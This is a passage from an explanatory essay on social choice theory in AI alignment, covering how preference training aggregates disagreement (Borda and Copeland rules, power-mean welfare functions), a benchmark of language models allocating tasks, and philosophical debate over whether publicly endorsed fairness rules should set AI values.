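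This method treats disagreement as noise around a shared opinion. If people really disagree, the reward model has to combine their views. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that, with unlimited comparisons and a separate score for every answer, the reward model ranks answers by the Borda rule, which the food charity also used. An answer's Borda score is the probability that a random person prefers it to a random answer from the pool that people compare. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) finds that direct preference optimization, a popular method that skips the reward model, also follows the Borda rule.

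As at the food charity, the result depends on which other options are available. Suppose 55% of people rank three answers X, Y, Z and 45% rank them Y, Z, X. A majority prefers X to each of the others, but everyone prefers Y to Z. If X and Y appear equally often, Y gets a higher score than X when Z makes up more than a tenth of the pool of answers. The pool often comes from a language model, so whether X or Y scores higher can depend on how many paraphrases of Z the model happens to produce.

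Before training, some developers replace each person's choice with the majority's choice. According to Halpern and colleagues, training then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many other answers each one beats by majority. X now wins no matter how often Z appears. Replacing the choices has therefore changed the aggregation rule, even though it looks like data cleaning.

Real reward models can't score every answer independently, because the same parameters determine all the scores. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that such a model can give the lower score to an answer that every annotator prefers. A rule that works in theory can therefore fail when developers fit it with a limited model.

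### Where the power p would go

To apply an explicit rule, developers would estimate a reward function for each person or group, combine the rewards with a power mean, and train the system on the result. Suppose two equally large groups disagree about a political question. One candidate answer sides with group A and has a reward of 9 for A and 1 for B. The other presents both sides and has a reward of 4 for each group. As in the running example, the first answer scores higher when p = 1, by 5 to 4, and the second scores higher when p = 0, by 4 to 3.

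But training only shifts probability toward higher-scoring answers, so the system won't always give the best one. In the idealised version that Halpern and colleagues describe, an answer's probability is proportional to its original probability times e^(β × score), where β sets the strength of the training. If both answers start out equally likely and β is 1, the system gives the one-sided answer 73% of the time with p = 1 and 27% with p = 0.

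The size of the scores now matters as well as their order. If the developers used the economists' form for p = 0, the scores would be 1.10 and 1.39 instead of 3 and 4, and the system would give the one-sided answer 43% of the time instead of 27%. The inferred p therefore doesn't determine the system's behavior on its own.

Developers must also decide whether to apply the rule to each answer or to each group's total over many answers. Suppose a second question offers the same choice, except that the one-sided answer favours B. If the system maximises the product for each answer, it gives two balanced answers, and both groups average 4. If it instead maximises the product of the groups' averages, it gives the two one-sided answers, and both groups average 5. Applying an inequality-averse rule to one answer at a time can therefore leave everybody worse off. The survey questions behind most estimates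 of p describe whole incomes or lives, which suggests applying the rule to totals, but reward models score single answers.

### What anonymous comparisons can't show

Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. The two answers have the same sum of values across people, but the first has the higher product. If each person compares the answers once, half will choose each. If the two answers' values were swapped, half would still choose each, but the second would have the higher product. The pooled data therefore can't distinguish the two cases.

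An even split can come from lasting disagreement or from people who don't care and pick at random because they have to choose. Anonymous binary labels can't distinguish the two, a problem *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines.

Even the sum is hard to compare across answers if some people feel more strongly than others. Suppose 70% of people prefer X by one point and 30% prefer Y by four. Under the usual noise model, people choose X about 52% of the time, although Y has the higher average. A population in which everyone slightly prefers X could produce the same 52%. Halpern and colleagues show that we can reliably find the answer with the highest sum only if the probability of choosing an answer rises linearly with its advantage over the alternative.

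They also report that the worst-case ratio between the best possible average utility and the average that standard training achieves grows at least in proportion to η, which measures how reliably people choose the answer they prefer, and at most in proportion to η². More reliable choices make the problem worse because they reveal less about how strongly people feel. When η is large, no method that gets one comparison from each person can guarantee a ratio much below η/2. Nash learning from human feedback reaches this limit. It looks for a way of answering that wins at least half of the comparisons against any alternative, rather than maximising the product of utilities as its name might suggest.

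*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* reaches a more positive result about the sum of people's utilities because it makes stronger assumptions. It assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features, that everyone's weights have the same overall magnitude, and that researchers can produce a comparison that tests any combination of features. One comparison per person is then enough to find the answer with the highest sum, but not to find out how unequal the utilities are.

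For example, half of the users in one population might like formal answers and half might dislike them equally strongly, while nobody cares much about length. In another population, length might divide users in the same way, while formality hardly matters. An inequality-averse system should take a middle course on formality in the first population and on length in the second, but the two datasets look the same because every comparison splits both populations in half.

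### Richer data

Asking each person a second question solves this problem. The first question could offer a formal, long answer and a casual, short one, and the second a formal, short answer and a casual, long one. If people differ over formality, each person picks the formal answer both times or not at all. If they differ over length, each person picks it exactly once.

The paper proves that two comparisons per person determine the whole distribution of preferences, which is enough for any welfare function. A single graded answer per person about whether they strongly prefer an option also determines it, for almost any threshold, if researchers can control how large the difference between the two options is. Both results assume an unlimited number of people. In practice, researchers need a large sample, and an even larger one to estimate the full distribution instead of just the average.

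Other formats also help. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) shows that asking people to choose the best of three answers can reveal how preferences are correlated, which pairwise comparisons can't. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes work by Chidambaram and colleagues that supports letting people give a third response instead of forcing them to choose. Halpern and colleagues add that how long people take to answer may indicate how strongly they feel.

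The easiest of these changes may be to keep a pseudonymous label for each annotator, since many annotators probably make more than one comparison anyway. However, labels don't put different people's utilities on a common scale, and giving everyone weight vectors of the same length assumes that all people feel equally strongly overall.

If people rank all the answers, developers can build a value of p into an AI system without estimating anyone's utilities. *Optimal Voting* derives the best number of points for each place in a ranking. The next table applies its formulas to three answers whose utilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with points scaled from 1 for first place to 0 for last.

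| Welfare function | First place | Second place | Third place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum (p = 1) | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Product (p = 0) | 1 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Minimum (p = −∞) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Summing utilities gives the Borda rule. With lower powers, second place receives more points, so avoiding last places matters more than winning first places. But the derivation assumes that every voter's utilities come from the same distribution, which treats all answers alike. This assumption excludes groups that predictably disagree about particular answers, as they do in disputes about values.

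### Systems with an explicit welfare function

Developers have built such rules into AI systems since at least 2022. That year, Michiel Bakker and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to write consensus statements for people who disagreed, and Raphael Koster and colleagues used people's votes to train a mechanism for redistributing money. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that train a separate reward model for each segment of the population. One such method, MaxMin-RLHF (2024), maximises the reward of the worst-off group, which corresponds to p = −∞.

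*Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a power function at an earlier stage, to decide whose preferences to ask about. An AI model predicts everyone's choices from their profiles, and a limited budget covers human answers to some of the questions. A person's utility is one minus the average squared error of the labels used for them. Someone whose labels are all 50-50 guesses has a utility of 0.75, and someone with perfect labels has a utility of 1.

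The method adds 0.5 to each utility and applies a power function, with extra weight for a chosen target group. In the main inequality-averse setting, the power is −5. A small improvement for a person with a utility of 0.75 counts 1.6 times as much as the same improvement for a person at 0.85. Without the added 0.5, it would count 2.1 times as much, so the choice of zero point matters here too.

With human labels for 20% of the comparisons, this setting closed 75% to 86% of the average gap in predictive performance between training only on AI-generated labels and training only on true ones. But the people were simulated personas with synthetic preferences, and welfare meant how accurately the labels represented them, not how much they liked the resulting answers. Ding and colleagues also chose the power p themselves. Their algorithm could use an inferred p, but one estimated from questions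 about income may not describe how people want accuracy to be shared.

### How language models allocate resources on their own

A developer could also leave the trade-off to the model. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested how 20 language models handle it. Each model assigned tasks, which stood for job opportunities, to 12 smaller language models of varying ability. Fairness was one minus the Gini index of the number of tasks each recipient got, efficiency was successes relative to cost, and the overall score was the product of the two. The table compares four of the models with three simple rules.

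| Allocator | Fairness | Efficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (March version) | 0.594 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.637 | 47.6 | 28.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.490 | 68.9 | 28.0 |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 0.415 | 44.3 | 18.0 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| Recipient with the fewest tasks so far | 0.959 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
| Recipients with the highest returns so far | 0.250 | 122.2 | 31.2 |

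Shi and colleagues conclude that most models have a strong utilitarian orientation, but the comparison rules suggest a different interpretation. No model's efficiency exceeded 70, while the rule that favoured the most productive recipients reached 122. Most models therefore gave up a lot of equality for a modest gain in output, and random choice scored higher than 15 of the 20 models. Part of the reason may be that the models saw only the three most recent rounds. Models that did well on a popular chatbot ranking also tended to rely on the recipients' initial ratings more than on their actual results.

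We can't estimate p from the experiment either. If a recipient's welfare is the number of tasks it gets, as Shi and colleagues assume, a utilitarian would hardly care who gets them, because the total stays about the same. Favouring productive recipients shows a concern for output, which is different from welfare in this sense.

The allocations were also easy to change. Shi and colleagues added different messages to ten models' instructions. Threatening a penalty for inequality or promising a reward for equality raised fairness by 0.08 on average, while appeals to norms or values raised it by only 0.02 to 0.03. Under the threat, Claude Sonnet 4's fairness rose from 0.49 to 0.72 and its efficiency fell by about a quarter. Limiting DeepSeek-V3's explanations to one sentence lowered its fairness from 0.59 to 0.45.

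Most of the developers have since released newer models, which may behave differently. But GPT-4 had favoured the option with the highest product of utilities when Moore and colleagues asked for a compromise, so the task and its wording probably matter as much as the model. Implementing an inferred p by describing it in a prompt would be risky. It would be safer to have the model estimate the utilities and ordinary code apply the formula, which would also let other people check the calculation.

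### From income and health to values

A p inferred from questions about income or health may not apply to disputes about values. Estimates vary widely within both income and health, and the applicants who divided grapefruit and avocados chose differently depending on whether the same numbers represented needs or tastes. A strong dislike of an answer about religion or abortion is neither a need nor a taste in that sense. People may think that some convictions deserve extra protection, or that a wish to see others treated badly should not count.

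Reported satisfaction is also less reliable than the figures a researcher sets in a survey question, such as an income of £10,000, because users can exaggerate their ratings and an inequality-averse rule rewards them for it. Suppose 999 users rate one answer 9 and another 4, while one user rates the first close to zero and the second 4. With p = −1, the second answer wins only if that user's rating of the first is below about 0.007. No survey can tell whether someone's utility from an answer is 0.1 or 0.001, so the choice would depend on how the developers treat low ratings.

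To test whether p carries over from income to value disputes, researchers could estimate each judge's p from questions about income. They could then show the same judges pairs of answers to contested questions, state how satisfied each group would be with each answer, and ask which one a shared assistant should give. If the income-based p predicts these choices about as well as a p estimated from other value questions, developers could reasonably reuse it. Otherwise, they would need separate estimates for value disputes, and perhaps for each kind of dispute.

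## Should the rule that people endorse set the values of AI systems?

Even if developers could reliably estimate the rule that most people endorse, they would need a reason to build it into an AI system. Some writers think public endorsement is reason enough, because nobody has a better claim to choose. Critics reply that popular ideas of fairness can be unfair. Some treat public judgments as evidence in a moral argument, while others want accountable officials to make the trade-offs. Together, these arguments support giving public judgments a lot of influence, but not copying an estimated p straight into a system.

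### Why the public may have the best claim

Developers who ignore the public's rule still have to use some rule. Layard and Oparina note that evaluations of wellbeing policies usually value a one-point improvement equally, whoever gets it. This is an alpha of zero, and the public was not asked to approve it. Training language models on pooled comparisons also applies a rule that the annotators did not choose, roughly the Borda rule. As Halpern and colleagues explain, it favours answers that most people find acceptable, and critics complain that it therefore ranks bland answers above distinctive ones.

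Layard and Oparina call their weights "ethically grounded", but they also write that how egalitarian to be is an ethical question with no scientific answer. These statements are consistent if the weights get their authority from the people who endorse them. A government would then follow the public's alpha the way a losing candidate accepts an election result, without having to believe that the majority is always right. Layard and Oparina accordingly refer to the idea that the median voter's view should be decisive. Futurism's *Crowdsourced Morality Could Determine the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* quotes a similar appeal to democracy from Ariel Procaccia, who helped design the voting-based system for self-driving cars. He said the system wasn't ready for use but showed that democracy can help with ethical decisions in AI.

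However, a survey differs from an election. YouGov told Layard and Oparina's respondents that their answers would be used for future research and publications, not that they would set spending priorities. Respondents heard no opposing arguments, and they can't vote again if they dislike the result. One in five said the questions made no sense to them. Elections also count confused voters, but a campaign first gives them a chance to learn what the choice involves.

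In 2020, the philosopher Iason Gabriel proposed a more demanding standard. He argued that developers should look for fair principles that people with different values can endorse on reflection, and that they don't have to discover the true moral theory. A median doesn't meet this standard, because it shows what the person in the middle prefers and not what everyone else could accept. Suppose 40% of people prefer p = 1 and could accept any p above 0, while 60% prefer p = −1 and could accept any p below 0.5. The median is −1, which 40% of people can't accept, but everybody could accept 0.25. Most surveys ask only what people prefer, so they can't show which values of p everybody could accept. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups came closer to Gabriel's standard when they agreed unanimously on a high average with a floor.

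### When popular views are unfair

Facts about what people endorse don't show what is right unless we add a moral premise. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019), by Tae Wan Kim, John Hooker and Thomas Donaldson, makes this criticism of work based on the Moral Machine. Noothigattu and colleagues claimed that their system makes "credible" decisions but never directly equated "credible" with "ethical".

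The gap between "is" and "ought" doesn't defeat the democratic argument, though, because that argument includes the moral premise that people have an equal right to choose the rules that govern them. Critics have to show that this right has limits, and the Moral Machine's results are good evidence that it does. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024), in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, report that the probability of being spared was 0.49 higher for young characters than for old ones, 0.35 higher for those of high social status than for those of low status, and 0.16 higher for fit characters than for unfit ones. The website used doctors, businesspeople, homeless people and criminals to represent status. Jaques (2019), in *Why the moral machine is a monster*, calls many of these results repugnant and points out that constitutions protect minorities because majority preferences are an unreliable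 guide to what we should do.

People's views may also adapt to the society they live in. The preference for saving high-status people correlates with a country's economic inequality. Schokkaert and Tarroux describe a model by Alberto Alesina and George-Marios Angeletos in which attitudes and policies support each other. Where taxes are low, income depends more on effort, so people think high earners deserve their money and vote for low taxes. Where redistribution is high, effort matters less to income, so people support redistribution. Two similar populations could therefore end up with different values of p, and neither value would be independent proof that the population's institutions are fair.

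Jaques's main objection is that an algorithm is a policy, not a person. A driver who swerves away from a child and hits an elderly pedestrian makes one terrible choice. If every car follows that rule, Jaques argues, a supermarket car park becomes a place where children can run around safely and elderly people can't go. Similarly, a rule that spares law-abiding pedestrians before jaywalkers amounts to a death penalty for jaywalking. Treating the rule as a policy also brings in options the dilemma leaves out, such as guardrails and better-placed crossings.

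The car park example seems exaggerated. Jaques also agrees with the engineers' complaint that such dilemmas are extremely rare, and if they are, the rule would hardly change anyone's risk. It would still rank elderly people's lives below other lives, which may be the better objection. The general point also applies to welfare functions, since a p that seems fair for one answer can leave everyone worse off when it is used for many.

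The repugnant results are partly due to the questions. Participants had to choose whom to kill and often knew only the people's age, job or build. Paulo and colleagues describe experiments in which Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray added the option of treating both groups equally. When participants had only the two original options, 96% preferred saving children to saving elderly people. In a later study with the third option, 39% chose to save the young and 61% chose equal treatment. Saving more lives remained popular, at 82%.

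The Moral Machine researchers replied that more than half a million participants could adjust their results with sliders, and that the preference for the young remained strong. Paulo and colleagues suggest that participants may not have wanted to contradict their earlier answers. It is also unclear whether people who chose equal treatment wanted the car to ignore personal features or to pick at random. The public is probably less prejudiced than the original results imply, which weakens the objection to following the public but gives more reason not to rely on a single survey. Jaques ends by asking whether someone could build an equally enjoyable game about the structural questions, and so objects more to the question the survey asked than to asking the public.

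Hubert Etienne rejects the whole approach. *When AI Ethics Goes Astray*, the University of Oxford's announcement of a talk by Etienne, describes the approach behind the Moral Machine as incompatible with moral investigation and computational social choice as a great danger to democracies. His 2021 article warns specifically against the voting-based system. The danger is real if a computed summary replaces public debate, but citizens can argue about a published value of p more easily than about a rule that nobody noticed in the training data.

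The Moral Machine team sometimes claims much less than its critics suppose. One critique, *The Immoral Machine* (2019), describes the project's aim as finding out what public morality is and programming vehicles accordingly. In CNRS News, however, members of the team write that their role isn't to question a German expert report's recommendation against choosing whom to save by age or gender, and that their project shows what people expect. Most of the objections don't defeat this narrower claim, but it gives developers no guidance when the public and the experts disagree.

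Inferring only p, with equal weights for everyone, would exclude some of these prejudices. Swapping the utilities of a doctor and a homeless person would never change the score, so no value of p could favour the doctor. But a survey could still yield a p above 1, which rewards inequality. In Capozza and Srinivasan's study, 35% of judges gave more weight to richer recipients.

### Public judgments as evidence

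John Rawls described moral reasoning as a search for reflective equilibrium, in which we compare general principles with our judgments about particular cases and revise either until they fit together. Philosophers traditionally use their own judgments for this. Schokkaert and Tarroux propose including the public's, since the intuitions of a highly educated male professor with a top-decile income may be strongly biased. They cite a fuller defence by Wulf Gaertner and Schokkaert from 2012.

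Schokkaert argues in *Mr. Fairmind is Post-Welfarist* that theorists' examples and tools can mislead them too. Their intuitions may depend on stock stories about lifeboats and inheritances, and they may favour principles that are easy to write as formulas. Arthur Pigou himself doubted that the transfer principle holds in general, but it became standard partly because it is easy to formalise. Schokkaert also draws on David Miller, who thinks philosophers should clarify what people ordinarily mean by justice. Miller holds that learning what other people believe, and why they disagree, helps us decide which of our own beliefs to keep.

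The economist Walter Bossert objected that a vote among uninformed people can't settle ethical questions, because the quality of the arguments is what matters. Schokkaert agrees that a vote can't settle them but replies that surveys can reveal arguments that theorists have missed. For example, many people reject some transfers from richer to poorer, and simply counting their answers might lead us to drop the transfer principle. But their reasons might show that the principle fails only for incomes and still holds for well-being.

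If only arguments matter, though, one thoughtful respondent could be as useful as a representative sample. A large sample still makes it more likely that researchers hear every argument, and it shows whether only one group holds a judgment. However, most of the surveys recorded people's choices but not their reasons, so they are poorly suited to collecting arguments.

Reflective equilibrium also doesn't determine a single value of p, because two theorists can start with the same answers, dismiss different answers as mistakes and settle on different values. Schokkaert and Tarroux think it is premature to use the survey results directly in tax analysis. They also warn against simply taking the average or median, since nobody has established when this leads to socially desirable outcomes.

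Hybrid proposals try to define what moral argument and observation should each contribute. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson would take principles from moral reasoning and use observation to establish the facts they apply to. For example, a principle might forbid actions that would defeat their own purpose if everybody took them. An ambulance driver who uses the siren to get to lunch violates this principle if other drivers would stop giving way once every ambulance driver did the same. Whether they would stop is an empirical question.

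For a welfare function, developers could use moral argument to justify equal person weights and a p of at most 1, then use surveys to choose p within that range. They would be using the surveys to choose among acceptable values of p, whereas in the siren case the survey establishes a fact about the world. Developers would therefore still need the democratic premise to justify following the survey results.

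Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair's 2025 book on self-driving cars also combines the two. According to *Enter Technico* (Hölzer, 2025), they hold that morality is found neither in the "ivory tower" nor simply in majority opinion. Hölzer largely accepts this but thinks the book lacks an engineer's perspective. Real systems can't handle the idealised dilemmas that people judge, and Hölzer recommends that cars normally brake and not swerve. An AI assistant faces a similar problem because, once deployed, it has to guess how well off everybody would be, whereas survey questions state this.

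### Leaving the trade-off to officials

Acland and Greenberg (2023), in *Distributional weighting and welfare/equity tradeoffs*, argue that analysts should not build inequality aversion into benefit-cost analysis, which adds up what a policy is worth to everyone in money. They accept utility weights, which correct for a dollar doing more for a poor household, but reject additional equity weights, which express how much more society should care about the welfare of the poor. They think that judgment belongs to decision makers who answer to voters.

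Acland and Greenberg mainly argue that a single weighted total hides the trade-off between total welfare and equality. Suppose that, after the correction for the value of money, the rich gain 100 and the poor lose 25 under one policy, while the rich lose 100 and the poor gain 75 under another. With an equity weight of 2 on the poor, both policies score 50. But the first raises total welfare by 75 and widens the gap between rich and poor, while the second lowers total welfare by 25 and narrows the gap. Acland and Greenberg would instead report the weight at which each policy breaks even, which is 4 for the first and 1.33 for the second. A decision maker then only has to say whether their own weight is above or below that number.

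Acland and Greenberg concede that they have "no defense" against people who regard social welfare as a single value, of which total welfare and its distribution are only parts. Many users of power means take this view. The proposal also requires a clear line between technical and moral weights. Under their central estimate of how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as income rises, a dollar counts about 32 times as much for a household at the 10th percentile of income as for one at the 90th. Across the range of estimates they show, the figure varies from 13 to 80. Whether a policy is judged worthwhile may therefore depend more on the supposedly technical weight than on the moral one, and Hammitt concluded that economists have to choose even the technical weight by judgment.

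The proposal is also harder to apply to AI. An official can study the trade-off in one regulation, but nobody can review every answer an assistant gives, so somebody has to choose a weight in advance. The closest equivalent would be an accountable body that sets the weight after seeing the effects that different weights would have.

It is unclear which body should decide. A company's executives answer to its owners and customers, but not to other people its system affects. Elected governments answer to voters, but American taxes seem to give the poor less weight than the public does. Acland and Greenberg quote Matthew Adler's remark that it is itself contestable who in government may act on contestable moral preferences.

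### Choices that come before the survey

Seth Baum argued in a 2020 paper that designers must answer three ethical questions before an AI system can follow people's moral views: whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them. Designers can't leave these questions to the system, because it needs the answers to work out what people think. They also can't settle them with a survey, because every survey already assumes some answers, and asking people how to combine their views leads to the regress described earlier.

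Whether a policy passes can depend on the method of measurement, as with the policy that gives the rich 100 while the poor lose 25. Suppose that life satisfaction measures welfare, and that the poor are at about 2 on the scale and the rich at 8 or 9. Layard and Oparina's ratings then imply that an improvement for the poor counts about twice as much as the same improvement for the rich. This is below the break-even weight of 4, so the policy passes. Cooper and colleagues' gambles imply a weight of roughly 8 to 50, so it fails. Even asking people which result they stand by assumes that considered answers count for more than initial ones.

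Baum's argument is not a reason to prefer experts to the public. As he notes, designers who choose an ethical theory themselves face similar questions, such as whether the interests of future generations or of the AI system itself count. They also need to defend their answers.

### What gives a judgment authority

If a new survey put the public's alpha at 1 instead of 0.48, someone who thinks public endorsement confers authority would update the AI system. Someone who treats people's judgments as evidence would first ask why the estimate had changed, and would not update if the only reason was a new answer format. An accountable official could consider the result, keep the old value and defend that decision to voters. Critics of popular morality would ask whether the new value treats anyone unfairly, however many people support it.

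These views also differ on which answers researchers may discard. Adjusting for the respondents who struggled with Layard and Oparina's task makes sense if the survey is a measurement, but if it is more like a vote, excluding confused people takes away their say.

Researchers can defend filters for comprehension or self-interest without knowing which answers are right, because these filters concern how people reached their judgments. Filters for prejudice, however, exclude answers because of their content. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* points out that leaving race out of the dilemmas is itself an ethical choice, and that the resulting values are neither an accurate picture of the culture nor ethically grounded. Such filters may still be justified, but developers should then present them as moral limits on the public's rule, with reasons, and not as part of what the public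 endorsed.

Finally, the rule may need to change after developers have built it into a system. All four views can accept revision, but one would revise the rule after a new survey, and the others after a better argument, an election or evidence of unfair treatment. Alesina and Angeletos's model suggests that new surveys alone may not be enough. If an AI system gives little priority to the worst-off for ten years, people may come to see that as normal, and the next survey would seem to confirm the rule. Researchers could check for this by comparing the answers of people who have lived with the system with those of people who haven't.
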